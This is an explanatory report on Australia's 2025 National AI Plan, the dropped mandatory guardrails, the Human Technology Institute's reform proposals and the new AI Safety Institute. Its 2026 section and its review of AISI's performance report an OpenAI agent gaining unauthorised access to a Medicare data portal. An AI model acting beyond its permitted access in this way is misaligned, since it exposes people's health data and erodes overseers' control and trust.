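# The Human Technology Institute's response to Australia's 2025 National AI Plan

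## What did the National AI Plan change, and what has the government done since?

The Australian Government released the National AI Plan, its policy on artificial intelligence (AI), on 2 December 2025. The plan has three goals, which are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For the third goal, it relies mainly on existing laws. Fifteen months earlier, the government had proposed ten binding duties, the "mandatory guardrails", for organisations that develop or deploy AI where an error or misuse could seriously harm people's rights, safety or livelihood. The plan does not include these duties. In 2026 the government returned to AI legislation, this time covering data centres, the use of creative work and the companies that build the most capable models.

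The Human Technology Institute (HTI) is a policy and research centre at the University of Technology Sydney that works on the law, governance and technical practice of AI. Its co-directors are Nicholas Davis, Edward Santow and Sally Cripps. HTI had long argued for reform of AI law, and it made submissions to both consultations that led up to the plan. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024) responded to the government's guardrails proposal in October 2024. The *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025) followed in September 2025, after the commission advised the government to pause the guardrails. HTI welcomed the plan and urged the government to carry out its promises quickly.

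### Three kinds of law

Technology-neutral laws, such as privacy, consumer and discrimination law, regulate conduct or harm whatever technology people use. A company that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether it does so through a salesperson or a chatbot. The main attraction of such laws is that Parliament does not have to rewrite them each time a new technology arrives. But somebody usually has to show, after the event, that a particular organisation caused a particular harm, which can be hard when an opaque AI system is involved.

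An AI Act is a single statute that regulates AI across the economy. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they reach the market.

Framework legislation is an option between the two. One statute sets out common definitions and rules, and other laws apply them. Australia's Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, for example, contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for use under other Acts. In the version the government suggested for AI, the common rules would have no force until another law referred to them. HTI uses the term a little differently, to mean a statute that sets default rules for high-risk AI but lets other laws depart from them to avoid duplication.

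### The 2024 guardrails proposal

The government consulted on all three approaches in September 2024. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources concluded that the existing regulatory system was not fit for purpose in responding to the distinct risks of AI. It found that many Australian laws place duties on the business that uses an AI model but few on the company that built it. Regulators mostly deal with harm after it occurs, and their powers and penalties differ between sectors. Parliament also drafted many older statutes on the assumption that a human makes the decision. The department contrasted AI with gene technology and nuclear technology, where specific rules govern development.

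The guardrails were its answer. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear internal roles and a strategy for complying with the law
2. run a process to identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use
5. make meaningful human control or intervention possible
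6. tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
7. give people affected by a system a way to challenge its use or its results
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance
10. carry out a conformity assessment and certify that they comply.

The last two duties went furthest. The ninth would require any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government. The tenth would require an organisation's high-risk system to be assessed before it went on the market, periodically after that, and again after any change that significantly affected compliance. The department left open whether developers, outside assessors or public bodies should carry out the assessments.

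It proposed assigning the work on each risk to whoever could best control it. For instance, a business that uses a model through its developer's interface may know little about how the developer trained it, so the developer would have to deal with risks that arise in training.

The definition of high risk had two parts. For systems with known or foreseeable uses, organisations would weigh possible harm to a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups and cultural communities, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. They would then consider how severe and extensive the harm might be. The department's examples included résumé-screening software that discriminated against women, and identity checks that misidentified women with dark skin more often than other people. The department leaned towards principles like these over a fixed list of uses like those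 in the European Union and Canada, because a list might include harmless applications and miss new high-risk ones.

The second part covered general-purpose AI. Since nobody can foresee every use of a model that can write, program and analyse, the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all such models. It recognised that this was broad, and asked respondents whether less risky models should face fewer duties and whether computing power would make a better threshold.

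On the legal vehicle, the department offered three options and set out the weaknesses of each.

| Option | Where the guardrails would sit | Who would enforce them | Main weakness in the department's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific approach | In each existing law, through separate amendments | Existing regulators | Slow and uneven, with duties before market release only where a regime already allows them |
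| Framework legislation | In one statute, with force only where other laws refer to it | Existing regulators, using their existing penalties | Still limited by the scope of existing laws, so it may miss developers |
| AI Act | In one statute, binding by itself | An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers | Possible duplication of existing duties, and the time and money needed to set up the regulator |

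The department's analysis rated the AI Act most favourably on coverage and consistency. The department thought careful drafting could deal with much of the duplication, for example by letting a sector's own law prevail where it met or exceeded the new standard. But an AI Act was only an option for consultation, never a commitment. Launching the paper, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, said more broadly, "Business has called for greater clarity around using AI safely", as AMTIL reported in *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The choice was still open almost a year later, when Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* described the government as preparing to regulate AI, "potentially through a dedicated AI Act".

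### The Productivity Commission's advice to pause

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, published the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The report recommended that the government pause all steps to mandate the guardrails until it completed its regulatory gap analyses, which are systematic checks of where existing law fails to prevent or remedy harm from AI.

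The Commission wanted reviewers to ask how much risk each use of AI adds to the risks people already face. They would then ask whether existing law covers the added risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement, and if not, how to change that law. The Commission wanted the government to write AI-specific rules only where it could not adapt existing frameworks well enough and a technology-neutral rule was not feasible. The same test would apply to the guardrails. The government had already commissioned some reviews, in areas such as health care and consumer law, and the Commission wanted the remaining reviews to start immediately.

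The Commission's underlying concern was that poorly designed regulation could stifle the development and adoption of AI. Early studies estimated that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by between 0.5% and 13% over a decade. After examining the assumptions behind those studies, the Commission judged that a gain above 2.3% was likely, which would translate into labour productivity growth of about 4.3% over the same period. Information Age reported that this was equivalent to A$116 billion. The Commission stressed that its estimates were highly uncertain. They make the decision about guardrails more important but do not settle it, because they describe what AI might add to the economy in total, not how much of that gain the guardrails would prevent.

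The Law Council of Australia supported the Commission's method but not the pause. In its response to *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it backed the gap analyses and agreed that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. It preferred to expand current laws, and add targeted new ones where necessary, rather than pass a comprehensive AI Act. But it opposed halting work on the guardrails because technology was changing quickly and the whole economy was rapidly taking up AI. A pause does little harm if the reviews finish quickly and someone acts on them, but considerably more if they drag on.

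### What the plan says about regulation

The government took a position close to the Commission's in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). It said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and described them as strong and largely technology-neutral, but accepted that regulation had to keep pace with a fast-moving technology.

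Existing agencies and regulators keep day-to-day responsibility for AI, and each must identify, assess and address AI harms in its own field. Regulators are to report any gaps in the law to the new Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests systems and gives advice. The government still considers portfolio agencies best placed to adjust the law for their sectors. This resembles the domain-specific approach of 2024, but without the guardrails that the earlier proposal would have written into each regime.

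The reforms in the plan vary a good deal in firmness:

- **Consumer law.** A Treasury review had found that Australians enjoy the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones. The government undertook to consult the states and territories on minor clarifications and to make the changes "when appropriate".
- **Privacy.** The Attorney-General was leading work on a modernised Privacy Act.
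- **Government decisions.** The government was working towards a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about people, in public services. Human decision-makers would remain accountable for key decisions.
- **Online harm and bias.** It was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias.
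- **Work.** It would analyse whether workplace relations rules respond adequately to the risks of AI.

The plan also lists reviews of health care regulation and medical device software, both of which had produced reports earlier in 2025. The government set no deadlines for the legal reforms, and much of the wording commits it to consulting, considering or analysing, with no stated result.

The plan offers businesses guidance on six essential practices for adopting AI and on labelling AI-generated content. In 2024, the department presented its Voluntary AI Safety Standard as preparation for binding rules, and the government's consultation had found broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. By December 2025, voluntary guidance was no longer meant to lead to binding guardrails.

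The plan is less explicit about what the government had abandoned, and names neither the mandatory guardrails nor an AI Act. The only measure the government expressly ruled out was a text and data mining exception to copyright, which would have let developers copy protected works to train AI without permission. MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, nonetheless told clients that there would be no standalone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails, and Mallesons, in *Australia's AI Plan*, called the approach "light touch". A week after the plan came out, the final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) already described the guardrails as the government's "previous proposal". These readings of the policy at the time were correct, but the government had not formally renounced the guardrails or an AI Act. It also said that it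 "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms called for more regulation.

Critics thought the government had adopted the weakest of its own options. Academics at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, pointed out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* that the government had floated relying on existing laws in 2024. They argued that the problems it had itself identified with applying those laws to AI had not gone away. This criticism is fair, because the plan contains no finding that the gaps of 2024 had closed. The better defence of the government's choice is the Commission's argument that the government should locate each gap precisely before legislating, but this defence depends on the government finishing the reviews and acting on them.

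### The return to legislation in 2026

The Australian Government (2026) replied in March 2026 to a Senate inquiry into the adoption of AI. It repeated that established laws remained the foundation and said that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator".

The government first changed course on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He was giving a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*, and said legislation would reach Parliament early in 2027. On the same day he set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the design of the standards and bring together other ministers' work. He said the government had until then responded to AI issue by issue and sector by sector.

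Information Age, in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, called this a significant change of policy. The government now wanted a national AI statute, which was a change in form, but the proposed law had little to do with the guardrails. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training, including its price. A media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also headed *AI in Australia's interests*, described this as a regulatory framework for "large data centres and AI training". Albanese said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, since that could cost Australia investment.

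Consumer protection took a separate path. On 20 July Rowland, Wells and colleagues outlined a series of AI safety priorities across several portfolios.

A security breach led the government to add safety duties for developers to its planned legislation. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The government commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI had reported the incident, and on 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and binding standards for frontier AI companies, the small number of firms that make the most capable general-purpose models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls through development and deployment,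 and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The regulator will be able to enforce significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety and security framework. The new duties are part of the Australian AI Standards legislation that Albanese had promised in July, as Telecompaper reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

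The November measures therefore revive several parts of the 2024 proposal. Testing, security and risk management were all guardrails, and the AI Act option included a dedicated regulator. The department had found that existing laws often missed the developers of AI models, and the November measures cover them too. But their scope is far narrower than that of the guardrails, because the new duties fall on frontier companies. The guardrails would have bound an employer that used an ordinary AI tool to sort job applicants, if that use counted as high-risk, and would have let the applicants challenge the result. Under the November measures, such an employer would remain subject only to existing law.

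On the day of the announcement, the government released the rapid review's 18 recommendations on handling cyber breaches that involve AI, and accepted all of them. Among other things, the reviewers asked the government to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour (conduct by an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intended) as well as cyber incidents, and to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. The duties Albanese announced already include rapid incident reporting. The government has so far agreed only to consider criminal penalties, and the bill due in early 2027 will show whether it goes further.

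## What AI laws had the institute asked for before the plan?

From 2023 onwards, HTI argued for regulating AI mainly through technology-neutral law, with a framework statute to keep the system coherent. Over the next two years, it changed its position on what that statute should contain and who should oversee it.

### The 2023 proposal for an Australian AI Act

In August 2023 the Human Technology Institute responded to a government discussion paper on safe and responsible AI with six recommendations. It asked the government to write a national regulatory strategy, give priority to reforms that earlier official reviews had proposed, and look for legal gaps where AI posed an especially serious risk. It also asked for an AI Commissioner to give independent advice and an assurance framework for private companies, a structured process for checking that an AI project meets legal requirements and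 good practice. The sixth recommendation was an Australian AI Act.

Despite its name, this Act would have looked little like the European Union's. HTI opposed a single statute containing every legal obligation on AI, and advised against copying the text or structure of the EU's draft. It did want Australians to have protection equivalent to that of EU citizens. The Act would have four functions:

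- to bring in reforms from the earlier reviews, including changes to other statutes
- to define key terms in one place, such as what counts as "reasons" when AI has informed a decision
- to establish the AI Commissioner and guarantee the office's independence
- to let the Minister for Industry and Science make rules, for example to create and update the assurance framework.

The Act would therefore have placed few direct duties on companies. Most obligations would have stayed in other laws or come later through the minister's rules. HTI modelled the assurance framework on a New South Wales policy under which state agencies assess their own AI projects and an outside committee examines those worth more than A$5 million.

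HTI also proposed that reformers first establish how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps with technology-neutral law. Where a law was sound but poorly applied, the government would raise the problem with regulators and courts. HTI reserved AI-specific law for cases where technology-neutral law was inadequate, such as facial recognition. Its model law on facial recognition, published in 2022, would ban high-risk uses with limited exceptions.

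### The 2024 submission on the guardrails

HTI welcomed the mandatory guardrails that the government proposed in September 2024. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), Santow called for legislation "by 2025 at the latest" and for better enforcement of existing laws in the meantime. Santow had sat on the government's temporary AI Expert Group, which, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), led the development of the proposal.

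HTI responded formally in October. In *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) took no position on the government's overall mix of AI-specific and technology-neutral reform. They assumed the government intended to legislate and advised it on how. Of the three legal options, they thought either framework legislation or an AI Act would work if well drafted. If the government chose an AI Act, they preferred something closer to Canada's draft law than to the EU's, because it was simpler. They did not think amending existing laws separately would be enough, because it risked inconsistency and confusing overlap.

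Many of the changes the institute wanted concerned the definition of high risk. It proposed a matrix of factors based on the human rights already listed in Australian law, along with the likelihood of harm and the possible benefits. The setting in which an organisation used AI would be only one factor. The institute contrasted a tool that manages a hospital's stationery with one that matches supermarket customers' faces to their social media profiles. A rule that treated all health care as high-risk would cover the harmless stationery tool and could miss the intrusive face-matching tool.

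Organisations would assess their own systems against the matrix but could ask a regulator to review the result. Defence and security agencies would have to apply for exemptions case by case, and a minister could prohibit systems that unjustifiably restricted human rights.

Farthing and colleagues proposed two additional guardrails. One would require a plan for safely retiring each high-risk system. The other would require government bodies to consult the people a system might affect, and they asked the government to consider a similar duty for business. They also argued that self-assessment was not enough for the conformity assessments in the tenth guardrail. They wanted outside auditors to check most high-risk systems and regulators to check the riskiest. They warned against mandating audits before there was agreement on how to conduct them, citing New York City, where companies had sidestepped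 a law requiring bias audits of hiring software.

When it made the submission, HTI had no final view on how to regulate general-purpose AI. The government announced binding rules in this field in November 2026.

### The productivity argument

In September 2025 HTI added an economic case for its approach. Its partner was the e61 Institute, an economic research organisation whose chief executive, Michael Brennan, had previously chaired the Productivity Commission. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, describe five channels from AI to higher productivity, starting with the least speculative:

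1. AI helps workers do their existing tasks better, as when a programmer reviews suggested code instead of typing every line. Unclear rules on data and intellectual property can discourage people from trying such tools.
2. AI takes over whole tasks. Firms may put off the investment if they do not know who will be liable for mistakes.
3. Firms reorganise their teams, workflows and decision-making around AI. Doubts about employment law add to the risk that they will have to undo an expensive restructure.
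4. Firms that use AI well gain market share, and new firms enter. Uncertainty about competition rules or access to data may hold back their expansion.
5. AI helps people produce new ideas, which many firms can then use at once. If nobody knows who owns AI-generated work, research becomes a riskier investment.

All five depend on spending that is hard to reverse. A firm that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its systems around AI cannot easily get its money back if a new law restricts what it is doing, so firms have a reason to wait when the rules are uncertain. Brennan and colleagues conclude that predictable regulation has value in addition to the value of good rules. They then compare three approaches.

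| Approach | Main features | What it offers business | Why certainty might not last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Minimal intervention, as in recent US federal policy | Few immediate burdens and fast adoption | Harm may provoke sudden new rules, and states may pass their own laws |
| Prescriptive | Detailed AI-specific rules, as in the EU's AI Act | Clear duties for known high-risk uses | Detailed rules may date quickly and weigh heavily on small firms |
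| Pragmatic | Technology-neutral law first, with exceptions where there is a strong case | A stable baseline of obligations that already apply | Regulators may lack resources or interpret the law inconsistently |

Brennan and colleagues favour the pragmatic approach because it focuses on outcomes and so can still apply when the technology changes. Firms already know their basic obligations, and regulators can adjust their guidance as new risks appear.

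Brennan and colleagues support the claim that uncertainty discourages investment with published economic research, including Gulen and Ion's 2016 work on government policy and corporate investment and Moore's 2017 work on economic uncertainty in Australia. But that research concerns uncertainty in general, not AI regulation. They rely on reasoning to rank the three approaches and offer no data on investment or AI adoption under each.

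They also assume that general laws give firms more lasting guidance than detailed ones. But a broad standard can remain in force for decades and still leave a firm unsure what it requires in a new situation. Australia had no AI-specific laws in 2025, yet Brennan and colleagues called its regulatory path "highly uncertain". They blame a lack of government direction and incomplete application of the existing laws. That is plausible, since the guardrails proposal had been pending for a year, but it means that technology-neutral law does not provide certainty by itself.

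Evidence from Europe is mixed. According to MLex, business groups complained that guidelines on the AI Act's high-risk rules had left legal uncertainties, which supports the doubts about prescriptive law. But *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper that draws on interviews, found that companies struggled most with overlaps between the Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, rather than with the Act itself. This suggests that how an AI law fits with other laws may matter more than whether it is specific to AI.

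### Five elements for an Australian approach

The Human Technology Institute used the joint paper in its submission to the Productivity Commission the same month. It called its five-part position a "third way" between permissive and prescriptive regulation.

HTI had asked for five things. The first was a quick analysis of regulatory gaps in the areas where AI posed the greatest risks. HTI thought a search through the whole of Australian law would be "Herculean" and unnecessary, because the priorities were already largely clear. Second, it preferred targeted, technology-neutral reform to fill any gaps the analysis found. Third, it wanted the government to carry out the reforms it had put off, especially to privacy law and to automated decision-making by government. Fourth, it wanted framework legislation for high-risk AI. Fifth, it wanted regulators to have the skills, money and powers to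 enforce the laws that applied to AI.

In the joint paper, Brennan and colleagues accept that some reform may need to be specific to AI, but their pragmatic approach does not include the fourth element, a new framework statute. Their productivity argument therefore supports HTI's preference for technology-neutral law more directly than it supports the statute. HTI wanted the statute for consistency. If each agency updated its own laws separately, they might define the same AI concept in different ways, and businesses would face higher compliance costs.

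### How framework legislation would work

HTI's proposed statute would state an objective, define risk and set out how to assess it. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The statute would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its effects, unless they can show otherwise. Existing regulators could oversee compliance.

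A retailer might, for example, buy AI software that ranks job applicants and marks down people with gaps in their work history, many of them women who took time off to raise children. Some details of this hypothetical example come from HTI's 2024 submission.

The retailer would first assess the software's risk. Its use in employment suggests high risk, and the ranking could affect a person's livelihood and their right to equal treatment. The software would probably count as high-risk, while a program that only booked the retailer's interview rooms probably would not.

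Reasonable steps would differ between the two companies. The developer would test the software for its intended uses and tell the retailer about the data behind it. The retailer could rely on those tests if it used the product as intended, but would have to run its own if it significantly altered the model. The retailer would also train the staff who oversee the system, tell applicants about the AI, and explain how to ask for a human review.

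Suppose a rejected applicant sues for sex discrimination. The presumption would make the retailer liable by default for any unlawful harm. If the retailer believed the developer was at fault, it would have to prove it, so the applicant would not need to work out which company was responsible. But she would still have to show that discrimination occurred. HTI's presumption determines who is liable, whereas a directive then proposed in the EU would also have helped claimants prove that an organisation's fault had influenced an AI system's output. That help may matter more than the presumption to someone who cannot see why software rejected her.

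In 2024 HTI also proposed a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter. Under it, the applicant could not sue merely because the retailer had skipped a test, but she could use that failure to support her discrimination claim. HTI preferred this to a new right to sue, which might have let people sue companies without suffering any harm that the law compensates. HTI's 2025 outline of the framework legislation does not mention the provision.

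If Parliament later wrote a specific rule on hiring software into employment law, that rule could replace the matching default and leave the others in place. HTI hoped this would avoid the overlapping rules that trouble companies in Europe.

HTI's model has binding defaults, which make it stronger than the government's version of framework legislation. In practice, it comes close to what some others called an AI Act. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), a consumer body, backed the AI Act option in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), saying it would provide "a default baseline" with room for domain-specific rules.

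### Where HTI and the Productivity Commission differed

HTI agreed with the Commission that regulation should be proportionate, based on risk and outcomes, and technology-neutral where possible. Both wanted gap analyses and updates to existing laws. They disagreed mainly about timing. The Commission wanted to pause the guardrails until the reviews were complete, while HTI wanted to develop them alongside the reviews. HTI feared that a pause would prolong uncertainty for business and leave the government to legislate hastily after a crisis.

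HTI also thought the Commission had weighed the evidence unevenly, by valuing the benefits of AI at A$116 billion but putting no figure on the harms. The complaint was reasonable, but HTI's own figures were rough. It suggested that AI might add around A$500 million a year to scam losses, based on a rise of more than 25% in early 2025 that a news report had linked to AI. That estimate attributes the entire rise to AI, and HTI's figures also show annual losses falling from A$2.7 billion in 2023 to just over A$2 billion in 2024. Its other main example was Robodebt, a government scheme that used automation to raise welfare debts. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion and instead paid out A$2.4 billion. As HTI acknowledged, Robodebt used a crude algorithm, not AI, so it is better evidence of the cost of poorly governed automation than of AI.

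The Commission had also suggested that Australia be a "regulation taker" and largely follow international rules. HTI replied that foreign rules no longer protected Australians automatically. Meta, for example, let European users opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI models, but did not offer Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it.

HTI opposed the Commission's plan for an alternative way to comply with the Privacy Act and supported a test of whether a company's use of personal information is fair and reasonable. The Commission later recommended such a test in its final report, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*.

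### Did HTI change its position?

HTI's principles changed little between 2023 and 2025. Its 2023 submission already included the preference for technology-neutral law, the focused gap analysis, the call to act on earlier reviews and the framework statute. HTI later stopped calling the statute an AI Act, and by 2025 it was contrasting its proposal with "an EU-style AI Act". This was mostly a change of label, because HTI had rejected the European model from the start. The emphasis on productivity was new in 2025, when HTI was responding to an inquiry into productivity.

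Two changes were more substantial. The five elements of 2025 do not include the AI Commissioner or the industry assurance framework, both central to the 2023 proposal, and rely on better-resourced regulators instead. The proposed statute also became more demanding. In 2023 it would mainly have supplied definitions, an independent adviser and a power to make rules, but by 2025 it would impose duties directly on developers and deployers and set out who was presumed liable when AI caused harm.

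## How did the institute respond to the plan and the AI Safety Institute?

HTI welcomed the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 25 November 2025, the day ministers announced it, and the National AI Plan in December. In its statements, it asked the government to move quickly, make overdue law reforms and support regulators. Unlike several other groups that had wanted stronger AI law, it did not object in either statement to the loss of the mandatory guardrails.

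### What the AI Safety Institute can do

AISI tests advanced AI systems, monitors their effects and shares its findings with ministers, agencies and regulators. In *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government gave AISI two kinds of problem to study. Upstream risks come from how developers build and train models, and downstream harms are those people experience when somebody uses a system. For example, if a lender's software treated some borrowers unfairly, AISI could analyse the problem and share its evidence, but the responsible regulator would decide whether to act.

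The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has four teams, according to the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings released under freedom of information law. One team tracks emerging risks and harms, one carries out technical evaluations, one advises agencies and regulators, and one handles their requests and follows up on what they do about the risks AISI identifies.

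In February 2026, officials told Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers" and would not offer a public advisory service. It therefore cannot force a company to hand over a model for testing or take a dangerous product off the market. AISI's *About us* page mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, so its access to their models depends on their agreement.

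In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton promised AISI the capability to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the government described a role that sounded weaker, writing in the plan that AISI would support existing regulators in ensuring compliance.

AISI's budget is small. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025), a report from the news agency AAP, put it at A$29.9 million. The department's briefing gives A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compared AISI's funding with around A$11 million a year in Singapore, A$50 million over five years in Canada and A$460 million in the United Kingdom's 2025 spending review. Australia's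 funding is thus a little below Singapore's and Canada's and far below the UK's. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, wanted to close that gap and proposed A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026).

### HTI's tests for the new body

In its November statement, the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) said AISI would play a key role in protecting Australians from harmful AI. Santow thought its main value would be technical expertise for policymakers, regulators and the agencies introducing AI tools. He said a lesson of Robodebt, the automated welfare debt scheme, was that government should lead in developing and overseeing trustworthy technology. Davis hoped for practical guidance that would give companies the confidence to invest.

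Davis also said the government had to bring technical and practical expertise to the design, and draw especially on the experience of the people most at risk when AI goes wrong. Davis said people would ultimately judge AISI on how well it worked with government, industry and civil society while staying independent of vested interests.

Some AI safety researchers had different priorities from HTI. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age that AISI needed a leader who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley. His colleague Alexander Saeri wanted AISI's mission to centre on frontier risks, and wanted it to have enough computing power to investigate the most capable systems. In its statement, HTI was more concerned with harms already familiar to Australians, such as scams, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

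### How AISI has done so far

AISI started slightly late. Officials had planned for it to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026, but it became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July speech, Charlton said AISI had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he did not name the models or describe any results.

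The government has done much of what HTI asked for on technical expertise. AISI's head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, and Charlton said the staff included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. He also announced that Paul Salmon, a specialist in human factors, would lead AISI's safety science research. In the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), Salmon had called the plan's retreat from comprehensive risk controls disappointing and said existing frameworks were not fit for purpose.

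There is less evidence that AISI has drawn on the experience of people at risk. In April the department held information sessions about the new body for unions, industry groups, community advocates and non-government organisations, but these do not show that the groups helped shape its work. Weatherall reported that Conroy planned to address harms to marginalised and vulnerable people as well as frontier risks, but the two research projects Charlton described both concern frontier risks. One, with the Gradient Institute, examined what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, and Rowland and colleagues reported in July that it was finished. The other, which the national science agency CSIRO leads, looks at how people can oversee highly capable systems and check that they do what their users intend.

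AISI works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, and signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts in May 2026. Charlton and Ayres, in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, said the British agreement would cover testing methods and joint research. Businesses get AISI's findings indirectly, through guidance written by the National AI Centre, another government body. That guidance may still provide the practical help Davis wanted.

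Collaboration worked less well in the Medicare incident. An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare data portal on 19 June, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. AISI heard about it nine days after that email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day, and Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. AISI was therefore not to blame for most of the delay. But Ayres had promised that AISI would be the government's "hub of AI safety expertise", and it learned late about the first incident of its kind in Australia. It had no power to make OpenAI or Services Australia tell it sooner.

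Independence is the hardest of HTI's tests to apply. AISI's staff must follow the public service's rules on conflicts of interest, which offer some protection against commercial influence. But AISI sits inside a department that also promotes AI adoption, and it needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. Neither fact shows that anyone has influenced its findings, but because no statute protects AISI's independence, it depends on the conduct of officials and ministers. HTI had wanted statutory protection for the AI Commissioner it proposed in 2023.

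HTI did not ask for AISI to have enforcement powers, though other commentators quickly pointed out that it had none. David Tuffley of Griffith University said he could see no clear lines of regulatory power or consequences for bad actors. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney welcomed AISI but said its advice had to feed into a regulatory framework with "real teeth". The government later decided to set up a new regulator to enforce its rules for frontier AI companies, as Xinhua reported.

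### HTI's statement on the plan

In December the UTS Human Technology Institute praised the plan for committing the government to share the benefits of AI, reduce inequality and protect workers. Davis said it "correctly puts workers and communities at its centre". Most of the statement, though, was about what should happen next. HTI wrote that success "will be judged on how quickly the Government fulfils its commitments". Davis singled out privacy reform as urgent and argued that businesses would invest in AI, and in governing it responsibly, only if they understood and trusted government policy.

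Santow was blunter, saying that Australia's failure to modernise its laws was "causing real harm in the community" and pointing to AI-enabled scams, deepfakes and abuse. He noted that the government had recognised the need to improve consumer protection, privacy, copyright and workplace laws, and urged it to act now. He also asked how it would support regulators as AI changed the organisations they oversee. He said legal protections were only as good as the ways of applying and enforcing them. This matters more under the plan than it would have under an AI Act with its own regulator, because the plan leaves nearly all of this work to agencies that already have other jobs.

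Davis told AAP that the plan "uses all the right language" but that Australians could remain exposed to harm if reform did not follow. He was especially worried about decisions people cannot see. Algorithms influence prices, loans and services, and he said customers may never learn that a company collected their data, let alone used it to deny them a service or charge them more.

Davis compared the change he wanted with the product liability reforms of the mid-20th century, which made companies answer for the unsafe goods they sold. He thought this "chain of liability" mattered even more now that AI was spreading. The comparison partly holds, because a loan applicant cannot inspect the lender's software, just as a shopper cannot inspect the inside of a kettle. Modern product liability law puts much of the responsibility on the manufacturer, who can. But someone who gets an electric shock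 from a kettle knows about it, while someone who pays too much because of an algorithm may not, and liability law cannot help people who never discover that they have a claim. Davis's example of invisible decisions is therefore also an argument for duties to test systems and tell people about them, both of which the guardrails would have imposed.

### Why did HTI not mention the guardrails?

In its December statement, HTI did not mention the mandatory guardrails, an AI Act, or the framework legislation for high-risk AI that it had requested in September. It gave no reason for leaving them out.

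Everything HTI demanded in the statement was something the government had already said it would do or had at least acknowledged as a problem. HTI may have decided that it could influence ministers more by holding them to the government's promises than by reopening an argument it had just lost.

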